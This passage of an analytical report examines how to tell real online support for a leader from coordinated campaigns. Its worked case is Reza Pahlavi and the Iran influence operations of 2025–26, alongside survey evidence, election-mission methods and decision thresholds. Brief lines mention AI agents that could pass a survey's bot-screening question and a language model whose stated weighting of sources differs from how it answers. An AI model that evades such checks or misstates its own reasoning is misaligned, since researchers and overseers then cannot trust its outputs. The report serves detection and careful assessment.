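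Before a finding affects a decision, someone who knows the language and the country should read a random selection of posts from each large group, not just the examples the tool has picked. Such a reader can catch sarcasm, odd phrasing and slogans with a local history. Xiong and colleagues list cross-language detection and real-time monitoring among the critical gaps in current research, and observers of a foreign crisis usually need both.

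### Testing a monitor before trusting it

An office can test a monitoring tool by adding known synthetic posts to a real sample and measuring how much the tool's summary changes. The synthetic posts must stay on the office's own computers. The office also needs to test the tool with genuine new posts, because a tool that ignored every new post would be unaffected by fakes but useless.

Suppose an office has 1,000 real posts about a leader, each from a different person, and a native speaker has judged 420 of them favourable. A tester then adds 250 favourable posts. If a monitoring tool counts them all, it will report 670 favourable posts out of 1,250, or 53.6 per cent, up from 42 per cent. That increase would be right if the added posts came from 250 real supporters, but wrong if they came from one campaign.

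| Posts added | Tool's figure | Movement | Share of the full 11.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| 250 copies of one text | 43% | 1 | 9% |
| 250 rewordings of one text | 51% | 9 | 78% |
| 250 posts by confirmed real supporters | 46% | 4 | 34% |

The tester should first run the unchanged sample several times, because a model's results may vary slightly. If they range from 41 to 43 per cent, the change measured for copied text is within normal variation. The tool gave the rewordings 78 per cent of the credit that real people would deserve, and they could change a summary from "opinion is divided" to "most users support the leader". It gave the real supporters only 34 per cent, perhaps because they used the same slogan and the tool merged them.

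An office would reject this tool's percentages if it had decided in advance that fakes should move them by no more than 3 points and real people by at least 9. It could still use the tool to find copied text. The tester should also check whether the tool's range for the share of fake posts includes the true figure, which is 20 per cent in both tests with fakes.

Testing a tool with one synthetic campaign proves little. Even if ten different campaigns all failed to move the summary, the tool could still be vulnerable to up to about a quarter of such campaigns, because a tool with a 26 per cent failure rate would pass ten independent tests about 5 per cent of the time. Thirty passes would lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

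The Telegram campaigns that Antonakaki and Ioannidis invented are a good example of how to vary the tests. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, with one or four campaign posts among them. Across 20 set-ups, they varied the wording, language, timing, links, number of channels and frequency of campaign posts, and ran some campaigns in a calm fortnight and others during the June 2025 war. They generated every campaign three times so that one unusual batch of text could not determine the result. They withheld the campaign texts to limit misuse.

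In TeleTwin, a simulated Telegram, the language model plays 100 channels, each with a description, examples of its past posts and a feed of recent messages, while the real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels arrive at their original times. Unlike adding posts to old data, the simulation can test how other channels react. Between 10 and 15 ordinary channels restated the campaign's claims in each run where it reached ordinary channels' feeds, and none did in the runs where it didn't. A monitor's test should therefore include accounts that have picked up a campaign's message, because the tool has to count them as separate people while tracing their message to the campaign.

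TeleTwin, however, is a poor substitute for a real sample. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict correlated fairly closely with the real volume (0.86), but on the first day of the war it roughly doubled, while the real volume rose more than tenfold. About half of its posts were about the conflict, compared with a quarter of the real ones. A good monitor might also fail on TeleTwin just because the simulated channels are so alike.

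Real data can make the test too easy. A classifier could tell TeleTwin's posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, so a monitor might pass by recognising the style of AI writing, then fail once ordinary users also write with AI. The tester can check for this by running some genuine posts through a language model and seeing whether the monitor starts to discount them. The Telegram tests also covered only English and Russian, and their fake channels had two weeks of history, while real operators may use accounts that are years old.

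The office should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model, the instructions or the way the tool collects posts, and on a fixed schedule in case the supplier makes changes without notice. It should keep some test posts unchanged so that results remain comparable, and write others with current models, since campaigns will use those models. Asking the model how it weighs sources cannot replace these tests. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model rated one kind of source as more credible but followed the other kind when answering.

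## Online support for Reza Pahlavi as a worked case

Reza Pahlavi, the eldest son of the last Shah of Iran, who was overthrown in the 1979 revolution, lives in exile in the United States and wants to lead a transition away from the Islamic Republic. In 2025 and 2026 Iran fought two wars with Israel and the United States, and between the wars it put down a wave of protests with mass killings, so foreign governments had urgent reasons to ask how many Iranians backed him. They could learn almost nothing about that number from his enormous online following, because real exiles, at least one Israeli-funded campaign and possibly Iran's own services were all adding to it. Surveys and protests were better evidence, though not enough to establish whether a majority supported him.

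When reporters in Israel asked Pahlavi in early 2023 how people had reacted to his visit there, he told them to look at social media and said, "The answer is right before your eyes," according to Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025).

### Two operations exposed in October 2025

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named a network of 53 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt PRISONBREAK. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) found strong signs that a single operator ran the network. The accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 per cent of their posts came from January 2025 on. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. The timing of their posts matched a working day in the Middle East, and at least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site.

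Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison, where Iran holds political prisoners, between 11.17 and 12.18 on 23 June 2025. At 12.05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the prison gate blowing up, which several news outlets republished as genuine. Half an hour later the network was telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates. The researchers inferred that the operators knew about the strike in advance. That is plausible, but they accept that a professional team could conceivably have made the video in the 48 minutes after the first bomb.

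Fittarelli and his team judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible, but said they could not attribute the network conclusively. They compared three suspects against ten pieces of evidence. All ten fitted Israeli involvement. Three fitted American involvement, six were ambiguous and one counted against it, so they rated it as less likely but possible. They considered any other government's involvement unlikely. Israel's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*.

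PRISONBREAK is weak evidence about Pahlavi's following. Its posts mainly attacked the government, and the researchers' report does not mention him. Most of the posts drew little response from real users. In an interview published by Citizen Lab, Fittarelli called PRISONBREAK an attempt to fake grassroots support that "never had any traction in real life".

The network did produce one kind of fake that affects the evidence discussed below. Iranians have long protested by shouting slogans from their balconies at night. Between 20 and 22 June the accounts posted at least nine videos of neighbourhoods supposedly shouting "Death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader. Some combined sound from one recording with pictures from another. Others were old clips that the accounts claimed to have filmed nearby. The accounts wrote in Persian for Iranians, but they also tagged BBC Persian and other broadcasters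 so that journalists would pick up the material.

The other operation did promote Pahlavi. The Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker reported that a private body with Israeli government support had funded a campaign run from Israel. According to Dawn, people with direct knowledge of the project told the newspapers that it recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram and used AI tools to help write the messages. Some of those involved felt pressed to also promote Gila Gamliel, the Israeli minister who had hosted Pahlavi in 2023. One AI-generated video showed her walking through a "Free Tehran" with Pahlavi and Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. The video's huge exposure was probably inorganic.

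The two operations overlapped slightly, since some PRISONBREAK accounts used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared Pahlavi's speeches. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* does not distinguish them, so the roughly fifty accounts from the Citizen Lab study appear to be the campaign for Pahlavi. Dawn does, but gives no size for the Pahlavi campaign. Neither newspaper reports a response to the findings from the Israeli government, Gamliel or Pahlavi.

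A later article, News Times' *Israeli outlet owned by top Trump donor reveals Mossad influence operations* (2026), relays a report that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, built a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts before Israeli operations against Iran. The evidence is second-hand, and the stated aim was to undermine the Iranian state, which is different from making Pahlavi look popular.

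### The surge of January 2026

Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025, and an internet blackout followed on 8 January. The next day, an online campaign to replace Iran's flag with the Shah-era lion-and-sun flag took off. *1 Million Posts, 400,000 Accounts* (2026), an analysis by the Arab fact-checking site Misbar, counted more than 400,000 accounts and nearly a million posts that used the flag.

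The language and location of these posts suggest that few came from Iranians in Iran. English made up 77 per cent of the activity. The United States accounted for 49 per cent and Brazil for 11 per cent, and neither Persian nor Iran appeared among the leading languages or places. The blackout explains part of this, since people who were offline could not post. It also means that the surge measured opinion outside Iran when governments most wanted to know what people in the country thought.

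The flag is also a poor measure of support for Pahlavi. X had just redrawn its emoji for Iran's flag to show the lion and sun, so anyone who typed it, including a supporter of the government, may have added to the total.

Misbar's evidence of fakery is mixed. It treated about 60,000 accounts with fewer than 50 followers as suspicious, but many ordinary people have few followers. It also found about 1,800 accounts created around the new year. Misbar does not give the size of the sample it used, but if these came from the full 400,000 accounts, they were less than half a per cent, far below the 9.2 per cent of ordinary accounts in Elmas's sample that were under a month old. Its better evidence is that some accounts were created within seconds of one another and did little except repost.

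In Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, European public broadcasters examined their own comment sections, covering at least 17.5 million comments posted on Instagram and Facebook between April 2025 and March 2026. The largest coordinated group, with tens of thousands of comments, supported the Iranian opposition and Pahlavi. One paragraph about the internet shutdown appeared hundreds of times with almost no changes. Comments on six broadcasters' posts shared a misspelled hashtag, with a lowercase "l" in place of the capital "I" in "Iran".

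Most of the broadcasters judged that the accounts probably belonged to real members of the diaspora, who were likely taking ready-made text from messaging channels, even though copying on that scale looks like the work of a bot network. In this report's terms, that is organised real support, as in the Tigrayan campaign. The German news programme Tagesschau also found a more automated group of posts, published minutes apart and nearly all containing the words "King Reza Pahlavi". Fittarelli told the Austrian broadcaster ORF much the same, describing mostly real people, some obvious bots, and a grey area of probably real accounts that work closely together. The broadcasters did not determine who was behind the activity.

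### One following, opposite sponsors

In January 2026 Treadstone 71, a private intelligence firm, and the security analyst Dancho Danchev issued a press release accusing Pahlavi's network of building a false following of millions and Iran's intelligence services of working inside that network to steer it. The best-known figure from the dispute, that 90 per cent of Pahlavi's online engagement was inorganic, does not appear in the release. Iran Prism's *The Anatomy of a Mirage*, an unsigned rebuttal, attributes the figure to the firm's full report and says the report held the government's cyber forces responsible. That goes further than the release, which accuses Tehran only of infiltrating the network.

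The firm's main evidence is that more than 356,000 accounts had creation times at exact 60-second intervals. Iran Prism answers that software for scheduling posts works in 60-second steps, but the release describes account creation times, not posting times. Rounding is a better explanation to test. If the data recorded creation times only to the nearest minute, every gap would be a whole number of minutes, no matter who had opened the accounts. Treadstone 71 could rule this out by running the same test on ordinary accounts, but the release includes no such comparison.

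The firm also measured how varied the comments were and concluded that scripts had written them. But the broadcasters found diaspora members pasting shared text, which would produce the same measurements.

Treadstone 71's evidence for Tehran's role is X's published location data, which placed some fervently monarchist accounts in Iran. Treadstone 71 says these accounts used a connection open only to officials with "white SIMs", cards that bypass the state's internet filter. Iran Prism replies that journalists, doctors and technology workers also hold such cards, and that some of them may simply like Pahlavi. The location data doesn't identify the accounts' owners, so it can't settle the dispute. The press release also doesn't give the number of these accounts, so it can't show that the government ran most of Pahlavi's online following.

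Other evidence counts against the idea that Tehran was building Pahlavi up. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, described at least 289 accounts posting identical Persian text within a minute of each other, some of it calling Pahlavi a "Zionist". This does not refute Treadstone 71, because a government can attack a rival with one set of accounts and infiltrate his supporters with another, but it does make infiltration more plausible than sponsorship.

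One test would be which monarchist accounts kept posting from Iran during the blackout, when few ordinary people could. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, reported that the research group Golden Owl had used similar reasoning on a network of about 3,000 accounts that it linked to Tehran. The group argued that staying active through the shutdown suggested privileged internet access.

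Both sides of the dispute have interests. Iran Prism, which defends Pahlavi's movement, says the report was picked up at once only by outlets affiliated with the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group that competes with him. It says the MEK's lobbyists then cited the report to Western politicians as proof. It also says the report was commissioned, but it bases this on the firm's choice of subjects and documents no payment. Atalayar's *Independent investigation reveals cyber activities by the Iranian regime* repeated the report's findings without criticism. An analyst should count all the outlets that carried the story as one source.

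| Investigators | What they examined | Size | Whom they hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fittarelli and colleagues | Persian posts urging revolt | 53 accounts | Most likely Israel |
| Haaretz and TheMarker, in Dawn | Persian posts promoting Pahlavi | Not given | A private body with Israeli state support |
| Misbar | The flag campaign | Over 400,000 accounts | Diaspora, Western right-wing and pro-Israel networks |
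| Eurovision News Spotlight | Comments under European news | Tens of thousands of comments | Mostly real exiles, plus some bots |
| Treadstone 71 | Pro-Pahlavi accounts | Over 356,000 accounts | Pahlavi's network, steered by Tehran |

These findings conflict less than the headlines did. Israeli operators, Iranian agents and thousands of sincere exiles could all have used #KingRezaPahlavi in the same week, and each investigator saw a different part of the activity. The evidence is strongest for the smallest operation, PRISONBREAK, which had 53 accounts, or about one for every 7,500 in the flag campaign.

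None of the exposed networks proves that Pahlavi lacks support in Iran. Suppose the 90 per cent figure were correct and applied to accounts, so that among 1,000 accounts discussing him, 900 were favourable fakes. If 950 of the 1,000 favoured him, 50 of the 100 real ones would be supporters. If 910 did, only 10 would be. A rise in visible support from 91 to 95 per cent would therefore mean a rise in support among real users from a tenth to half. Iran Prism makes the opposite mistake when it argues that a man with millions of supporters could not have a following that is 90 per cent fake, since someone could add enough fakes to reach that share.

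The networks also do not show that Pahlavi ordered them. Treadstone 71 writes of "Pahlavi's bot farm", but the published accounts of the Israeli campaign trace its money to others and do not accuse him of commissioning it. The fake accounts do not mean that the protests are foreign-led, either. L'Orient Today notes that by joining a genuine Iranian protest, the fake accounts strengthened the government's claim that outsiders control its critics. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at an Israeli security institute, told the Israeli reporters that promoting Pahlavi was a mistake for the same reason.

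### Surveys inside Iran

The most informative evidence comes from GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands that surveys Iranians through software they use to get round censorship. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki 2026) reports its survey of 20 to 27 June 2026, which drew 31,450 usable responses from inside Iran. About 48 per cent viewed Pahlavi favourably, 35 per cent unfavourably, and 16 per cent had no opinion. Respondents remembered their earlier views as slightly more favourable, so the protests and the war seem to have lowered his favourability by about four points.

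He did worse on harder questions. Only 34 per cent wanted a monarchy of any kind, against 28 per cent for a republic and 13 per cent for the Islamic Republic. Another 25 per cent had no preference or said they knew too little to choose. In GAMAAN's 2024 survey, 31 per cent chose him when asked about leaders, according to Iran International. The next most popular opposition figure, the rapper Toomaj Salehi, had 6 per cent. Pahlavi's support was 42 per cent in the northern province of Gilan but below 20 per cent in Kurdish and Azeri regions.

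Pahlavi's support predates the exposed campaigns. CPNN's *Iran protests 2026*, a reprinted article about GAMAAN's surveys, describes his base as stable between 2022 and 2025, with about a third of Iranians strongly for him and a third strongly against. Operators opened the PRISONBREAK accounts only in 2023 and barely used them before 2025. So the fake accounts cannot have created his following, and the stable figures give little sign that they enlarged it.

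GAMAAN describes the survey's sampling as random because the software offers the questionnaire to users as they connect, but those users then decide whether to answer. The resulting sample differed greatly from Iran's population. Men made up 77 per cent of it, and graduates 68 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of literate Iranians aged 15 and over. People under 30 were 8 per cent of the sample and 28 per cent of that population, and rural residents were 5 per cent instead of 20. GAMAAN weighted the answers to correct this, which reduced the effective sample size from 31,450 to about 6,200. Weighting also makes each answer from a scarce group count several times over, so a modest number of false responses in such a group could distort the results more than their share of the sample suggests. GAMAAN included a question to catch bots, but it would offer little protection against AI agents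 like the one Westwood built.

Once weighted, the sample matched official figures on employment and came close to outside figures on income and health insurance. That is more reassuring about the sample's demographics than about its politics. In 2020, face-to-face interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international study, found that 69 per cent of Iranians called religion very important in their lives. GAMAAN's 2026 figure was 22 per cent, although the two surveys' results on family, friends and work were similar.

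The reason for that gap matters a great deal for estimating Pahlavi's support. If Iranians hide their irreligion from an interviewer at the door, GAMAAN's figure is more accurate. If religious people are less likely to use censorship-evading software or to answer a questionnaire run by exiles, GAMAAN has missed many of the people who like him least. Both are probably true to some extent, and some of the gap may reflect real change during the six turbulent years between the surveys.

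GAMAAN's figure for protest participation is another reason for caution. A quarter of respondents said they had joined the January protests, which would mean about 14 million people. Other estimates put the peak at several million. Some of the difference arises because the survey counts everyone who joined on any day, however briefly, but the sample may also contain too many protesters.

### Chants, slogans and rallies

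Chanting a leader's name in front of armed police is far more dangerous than reposting a flag. Iran Prism reports that Iran International's researchers coded 641 instances of chanting in 453 videos of the January protests from 91 locations, and that 31.8 per cent of those instances were pro-Pahlavi. Faking that many videos from that many places would be much harder than making PRISONBREAK's nine balcony videos, although some of the protest videos could still have fake audio.

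The percentage is less reliable than the evidence that the chants took place. Crowds in the same place tend to shout the same things. If chants from one location had a correlation of 0.5, the 641 would be equivalent to about 160 independent observations, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The sample also includes only videos that got out of a country under blackout and reached a broadcaster that critics consider partial. Fair Observer sets out the critics' case that Persian-language media abroad favour Pahlavi and neglect other voices. In 2023 several journalists resigned from such outlets during a campaign against this bias.

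Iran Prism claims that the 31.8 per cent confirms the polling because it nearly equals GAMAAN's 31 per cent. The match is closer to coincidence than to confirmation, since the 31.8 per cent is a share of chants among people already protesting, while GAMAAN's figure is a share of the whole literate population, including the government's supporters. A Pahlavi supporter may also spend the evening shouting "Death to the dictator", which counts as a chant for nobody.

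The answers to GAMAAN's questions about the protests are better evidence. Among respondents who had joined the protests, 55 per cent named Pahlavi's call to protest as a reason, behind dissatisfaction with the Islamic Republic (71 per cent) and prices and corruption (62 per cent). If those answers were accurate, his call helped bring out roughly one literate Iranian in seven. Few exiled politicians could match that, and monarchists are right to object when people dismiss his support as the work of bots.

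Pahlavi's opponents have evidence too. In The New Arab's *'We don't want a king, we don't want a mullah'* (2026), protesters inside Iran said the media had wrongly presented monarchists as the leaders of the uprising. In GAMAAN's survey, 59 per cent agreed with the slogan "Death to the oppressor, whether Shah or Supreme Leader", while 50 per cent agreed with one predicting Pahlavi's return. Many people hold views that activists consider incompatible. More than half of those who strongly agreed with the first slogan also strongly agreed with one favoured by monarchists that condemns mullahs, leftists and the MEK. Sorting Iranians into camps by the slogans they repeat online would therefore misplace a large share of them.

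Supporters have also rallied for Pahlavi in cities across Europe and North America. Large rallies are good evidence of opinion among exiles, and surveys point the same way. PAAIA (2026), an Iranian American organisation, commissioned a national survey of 450 Iranian Americans that March. When the question named no one, 45 per cent wanted the United States to avoid taking positions on opposition leaders and 42 per cent wanted it to engage. However, 59 per cent favoured American backing for Pahlavi when asked about him by name, and only 8 per cent favoured backing the MEK. These results cannot be applied to people in Iran, since exiles left for particular reasons and do not live with the consequences of a failed revolt.

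### A range for support inside Iran

Pahlavi's online following should have had almost no weight in an estimate of his support inside Iran, because it would very likely have appeared whether that support was 20 per cent or 60. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30 per cent chance that most Iranians backed him, and put the chance of such a following at 98 per cent if they did and 90 per cent if they did not. Seeing it should then raise the 30 per cent to only 32. A government could still have learned from the posts, for example, when Pahlavi called for protests and which towns appeared in the footage.

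An estimate of the share of literate Iranians who view him favourably therefore has to start from GAMAAN's figure of 48 per cent. Several assumptions can change this estimate.

| Assumption | Share viewing Pahlavi favourably |
|---|---|
| The June 2026 survey is right as published | 48% |
| People with no opinion divide like everyone else | 58% |
| Speakers of minority languages get their full weight | About 46% |
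| 20 per cent of Iranians prefer the Islamic Republic, instead of 13 | 45% |
| 30 per cent do | 39% |
| 40 per cent do | 34% |

Adjusting for language lowers estimated support by only about two points. Persian speakers made up 70 per cent of the weighted sample, but Ethnologue, a language reference work, puts them at 60 per cent of the population. The adjustment moves ten points of weight to groups whose support is perhaps 20 points lower.

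The estimate of Pahlavi's support changes most with the number of government loyalists whom the survey missed. The calculation assumes that none of them likes Pahlavi, so all his support comes from the other 87 per cent, 56 per cent of whom support him. Each extra ten points of loyalists therefore lowers his estimated support by more than five points. A loyalist share of 40 per cent is three times the published figure and deliberately pessimistic, but the religion question shows why an observer cannot rule out a large error.

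A reasonable estimate is therefore that between about a third and somewhat over half of Iranians viewed Pahlavi favourably in June 2026. Because this range includes 50 per cent, an observer asked whether most Iranians viewed him favourably should answer "cannot tell".

Fewer people would make Pahlavi their first choice. GAMAAN's *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (2025) found that about 70 per cent of Iranians opposed the Islamic Republic's continuation. If Pahlavi's 31 per cent support came entirely from that group, and only half the population were actually opposed, his support would fall to 22 per cent.

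The high estimate comes from *Measuring Political Support Under Censorship* (2026), a preprint that uses the same survey. It gives Pahlavi 59 per cent, and 77 per cent after adjustments for fear, growth since 2024 and protest behaviour. Those figures cover only people who oppose the government and name a leader they prefer. If his 31 per cent of the whole sample is 59 per cent of that group, the group contains about 525 of every 1,000 people surveyed. Raising his share of it to 77 per cent gives 404 people, or 40 per cent of the whole sample. The same survey can therefore produce headlines of both 31 and 77 per cent, because the higher figure uses a smaller group and a fairly generous correction.

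That puts the share who would choose him first between about a fifth and two-fifths. Even at the low end, he would probably be the most popular opposition figure by a wide margin, since the next one in the 2024 survey had 6 per cent.

Both ranges cover opinion only up to June 2026 and exclude the tenth of adults who cannot read. A government could have narrowed them most by finding out how many Iranians still support the Islamic Republic, which it could not learn by counting posts about Pahlavi.

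## Reporting the finding and acting on it

Even when observers cannot tell whether a majority supports a leader, as in Pahlavi's case, they may know how many posts there were, who probably wrote them and what other evidence exists. The report should state these findings separately, because an editor who has to combine them will probably keep only the largest number.

### Four statements instead of one

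A report on online support has to cover how many posts there were, whether they came from real people, who organised or sponsored them, and what the wider public thinks. The evidence can be strong on one of these and weak on the rest. For example, an analyst could have reported with high confidence that there were many tweets about Tigray and that most came from real people whose organisers were known, while having no idea what Ethiopians as a whole thought.

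The table shows how an analyst might report the hypothetical weekend campaign by thirty people before learning who they are. The survey in the last row is also hypothetical.

| Subject | Model wording | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | "From Friday to Sunday, 15,000 accounts published 80,000 posts about the leader. Seven in eight were favourable." | High, because the office collected and counted the posts |
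| Authenticity | "One campaign probably wrote about three-quarters of the posts, using some 3,000 accounts." | Moderate, because the accounts' timing and claims match but the platform has not shared its records |
| Sponsor | "We do not know who ran these accounts." | No judgement, because no evidence points to anyone |
| Actual opinion | "These posts do not show how many people support the leader. A telephone survey last year found 35 per cent." | Low, because the survey is a year old and many people refused to answer |

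The sponsor line leaves out that the posts helped the leader, because readers would take this as an accusation that the leader paid for them. Admirers abroad, a foreign state or a rival hoping to discredit the leader could also have paid.

"Probably" describes how likely a claim is, while "moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence for it is. ICD 203, a directive for American intelligence analysts, forbids them to combine confidence and probability in one sentence. Giving the probability as a number also reduces ambiguity. In 1951, American analysts jointly wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", and it later emerged that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

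The analyst should also write a one-sentence summary, since somebody will shorten the report. For this campaign, it could be "Most posts praise the leader, but one campaign probably wrote most of them, and we cannot tell how many people agree." That summary would have been harder to turn into "the leader enjoys broad popular support".

Some common terms overstate the finding. "Bots" implies that no people were involved, and "fake movement" discredits everyone who took part. "No evidence of manipulation" can sound as if manipulation has been ruled out, so it is better to state what the checks could have found, as in "We found no copied text, but our checks might miss a campaign that varied its wording."

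### What election missions can say

An election observation mission has to judge whether the campaign was fair, including whether anyone misled voters with false displays of support. EODS's *EU EOM Guidelines for Observing Online Election-Related Content* (2025) sets out how EU missions should do this. A mission does not need to estimate how much support each candidate has, because the vote shows that.

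A mission starts by mapping the online environment, including internet use, platforms, languages, the most influential accounts and any manipulation that earlier investigators found. Because it is in the country only briefly, it then cross-checks its results with local civil society groups, the election authority and other monitors. It also judges how widely a misleading message is likely to spread, since one shared within a small like-minded group probably matters less than one that an influencer or paid advertising carries across platforms.

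EODS defines information manipulation by deceptive behaviour rather than false content. That definition suits faked support, because fake accounts can praise a leader without making a false claim. In its toolkit, EODS says analysts should first work out what is normal for each platform and type of account, since three million views may be exceptional in one country and common in another.

An observer mission that finds a campaign of faked support had little reach can report that few voters saw it, without implying that the posts did no harm. They may still mislead foreign analysts, whose software counts posts whether or not voters saw them.

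EODS admits that EU missions "do not have the capacity to directly monitor" foreign manipulation campaigns, so they exchange information with EU delegations and other EU bodies. Under the EODS toolkit, missions should describe the techniques they observe and their effects, but not label a case as foreign interference, because that would require identifying who was behind it. This restraint is sensible, but it means that a mission's silence about foreign interference is not evidence that there was none.

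In January 2026 the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports election monitors, issued a guide for local groups called *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*. The guide argues that nonpartisan citizen observers are better placed than international ones to monitor generative AI in elections, because they understand online slang and local trends and can keep watching between elections, when manipulated narratives tend to take root. NDI offers no test of this claim, but it is plausible. One of the guide's examples is "Anita Pettit", an AI-generated investigative journalist who gained followers and planted stories across West Africa. A local reporter could probably have found out with a few phone calls that no newsroom knew her.

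Local groups have weaknesses too. NDI reports that their funding is shrinking, and a hostile government can put pressure on them. Like foreign missions, they can't see a platform's internal records.

Agreement between a mission and a local group may not be independent confirmation. The EODS toolkit suggests asking local analysts for accounts and keywords to monitor, but a mission that follows a local group's list will mostly look at the same posts as the group. It would be better for the mission to draw its own sample first and compare results afterwards.

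### The Philippines in 2025

The EU's mission to the Philippine midterm elections of 12 May 2025 shows what these methods can establish. Its social media unit of six monitors and two assistants followed 2,305 accounts, about two-thirds of them belonging to candidates. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025), the unit assessed 99,642 posts between 28 March and 11 May, 51,829 of them about the election.

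The unit found good evidence of inflated popularity. Some candidates gained more than a million followers during the campaign, sometimes 100,000 overnight, and the EU Election Observation Mission concluded that no campaign activity could explain the growth. Their posts then got more impressions, and one council candidate's average impressions rose tenfold from 122. The mission noted that inflating popularity this way was legal but could influence voters by making a candidate look more important.

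The mission wrote that the candidates had inflated their own numbers. Its published charts show sudden growth but not who paid for it, so it would have been safer to write that someone had inflated them. The mission also required accounts in its sample to have at least 3,000 followers, so bought followers could have helped an account qualify.

The unit could not establish how much of the online debate was paid for. Chi (2025), in *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*, quotes the mission's social media analyst, Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, as saying that troll farms were "very hard to find". Platform staff had told the mission that information about troll farms was getting harder to obtain. Operators no longer relied on identical messages and hashtags, and the analyst said the full picture was beyond the mission's scope. The groups under suspicion included the "Die Hard Duterte Fans",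 admirers of the former president Rodrigo Duterte. The mission's contacts saw them as both trolls and people with authentic political views, and they may be both.

The mission's best-known conclusion was that disinformation had a limited impact. The mission pointed to the small number of false stories that fact-checkers reviewed, 57 of them about the election, and to quick removals. Meta approved 94 per cent of the election commission's 1,326 takedown requests within 24 hours. These figures cover only content that somebody noticed and objected to, and fact-checkers look for false statements. A troll farm that simply praised a senator would hardly appear in them. A diplomat should not read the mission's conclusion to mean that the online support was genuine.

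Advertising records have a similar gap. Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* points out that platforms' advertising libraries show only open spending. In the 2022 presidential race, Leni Robredo spent the most on Facebook advertisements. Ferdinand Marcos, who won, registered none, but inauthentic activity supporting him was widespread. In 2025, smear operations against two opposition senators came to light only after both had won seats in the election.

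### When a government or donor should act

A foreign ministry or donor has to choose a response, and the right belief at which to act depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let p be the chance that a cause really has the support it appears to have, c the cost of backing it if it does not, and m the cost of ignoring it if it does. Acting costs (1 − p)c on average and holding back costs pm, so acting is better when

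p > c / (c + m).

If backing an unsupported cause does four times as much harm as ignoring a supported one, acting is justified only when the observer's confidence that the support is real exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. At exactly 80 per cent, acting in 100 such cases would produce 20 mistakes with 4 units of harm each, and holding back would produce 80 mistakes with 1 unit each, so the total harm is 80 units either way.

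The costs differ greatly between decisions. The ratios below are illustrations, and a ministry would have to set its own.

| Decision | Cost of wrongly backing, relative to wrongly ignoring | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting with the leader | 0.25 | 20% |
| Small grant paid in stages | 1 | 50% |
| Public statement that the people support the cause | 4 | 80% |
| Imposing or lifting broad sanctions because the public wants it | 6 | 86% |
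| Recognition as the country's government | 9 | 90% |

Recognising a government needs the most certainty because it is hard to undo and can affect who controls embassies and state money abroad. In January 2019 the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's legislature, as interim president, and dozens of other countries followed. He never gained control of the state, and his allies voted to end the interim government almost four years later. Those countries relied on a constitutional argument, not on signs of online support, but the episode shows how long such a commitment can last.

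Popular support matters when a government justifies broad sanctions, or their removal, by what the population wants. It is irrelevant to sanctions on an official for torture, which depend on evidence of torture. A mistake about broad sanctions mostly harms people inside the country, while those posting about the sanctions may live abroad.

Grants are easier to correct, since a donor can pay in stages and check whether real people attend the first events. The main danger is that a hostile government may prosecute the recipients for taking foreign money. Popularity is also the wrong test for many grants, since a minority-language radio station or a group of election monitors may deserve support even if few people back it.

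The risk of a public statement depends on its wording. A ministry can condemn the shooting of protesters without knowing how many people agree with them, but it needs strong evidence before announcing that "the people have spoken", because the leader will quote that sentence for years.

In the earlier worked example, belief was 36 per cent after a display of support and 77 per cent after a strike. With these ratios, the display alone would justify a meeting. The strike would also justify a small grant, but not a statement that the people support the cause.

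Ignoring a real movement can also do more harm than backing a fake one. If the movement faces a massacre that a warning might prevent, ignoring the movement could do four times as much harm, and the threshold would then fall to 20 per cent.

Waiting for better evidence is often the best choice. Suppose belief stands at 60 per cent, and wrongly acting does four units of harm while wrongly holding back does one. The average harm is then 0.6 units from holding back and 1.6 from acting. A survey that gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the belief is true, would reduce the average to 0.22. In 100 cases it would wrongly lead the ministry to act in 4, causing 16 units of harm, and wrongly lead it to hold back in 6, causing 6. The survey would therefore prevent up to 0.38 units of harm on average, less any harm caused by delay. Evidence is most useful when belief is near the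 threshold for acting, and of little use when no plausible result would change the decision.

Officials should decide how harmful it would be to accept faked support, compared with dismissing real support, before any display of support appears. This is because someone who already wants to recognise a leader can easily persuade colleagues that a mistake would do little harm.

Commercial risk analysts usually make forecasts rather than endorsements, so they can give clients a probability and let each client weigh its own costs. They may be more interested in a faked movement's sponsor than in its support, because the movement still shows that somebody with money wants a change of leader. That may matter to an investor even if few voters agree.

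### Rewarding a fake and dismissing a real movement

Rewarding a faked movement wastes money, gives an unpopular leader standing that rivals lack, and shows other campaigns that the method works.

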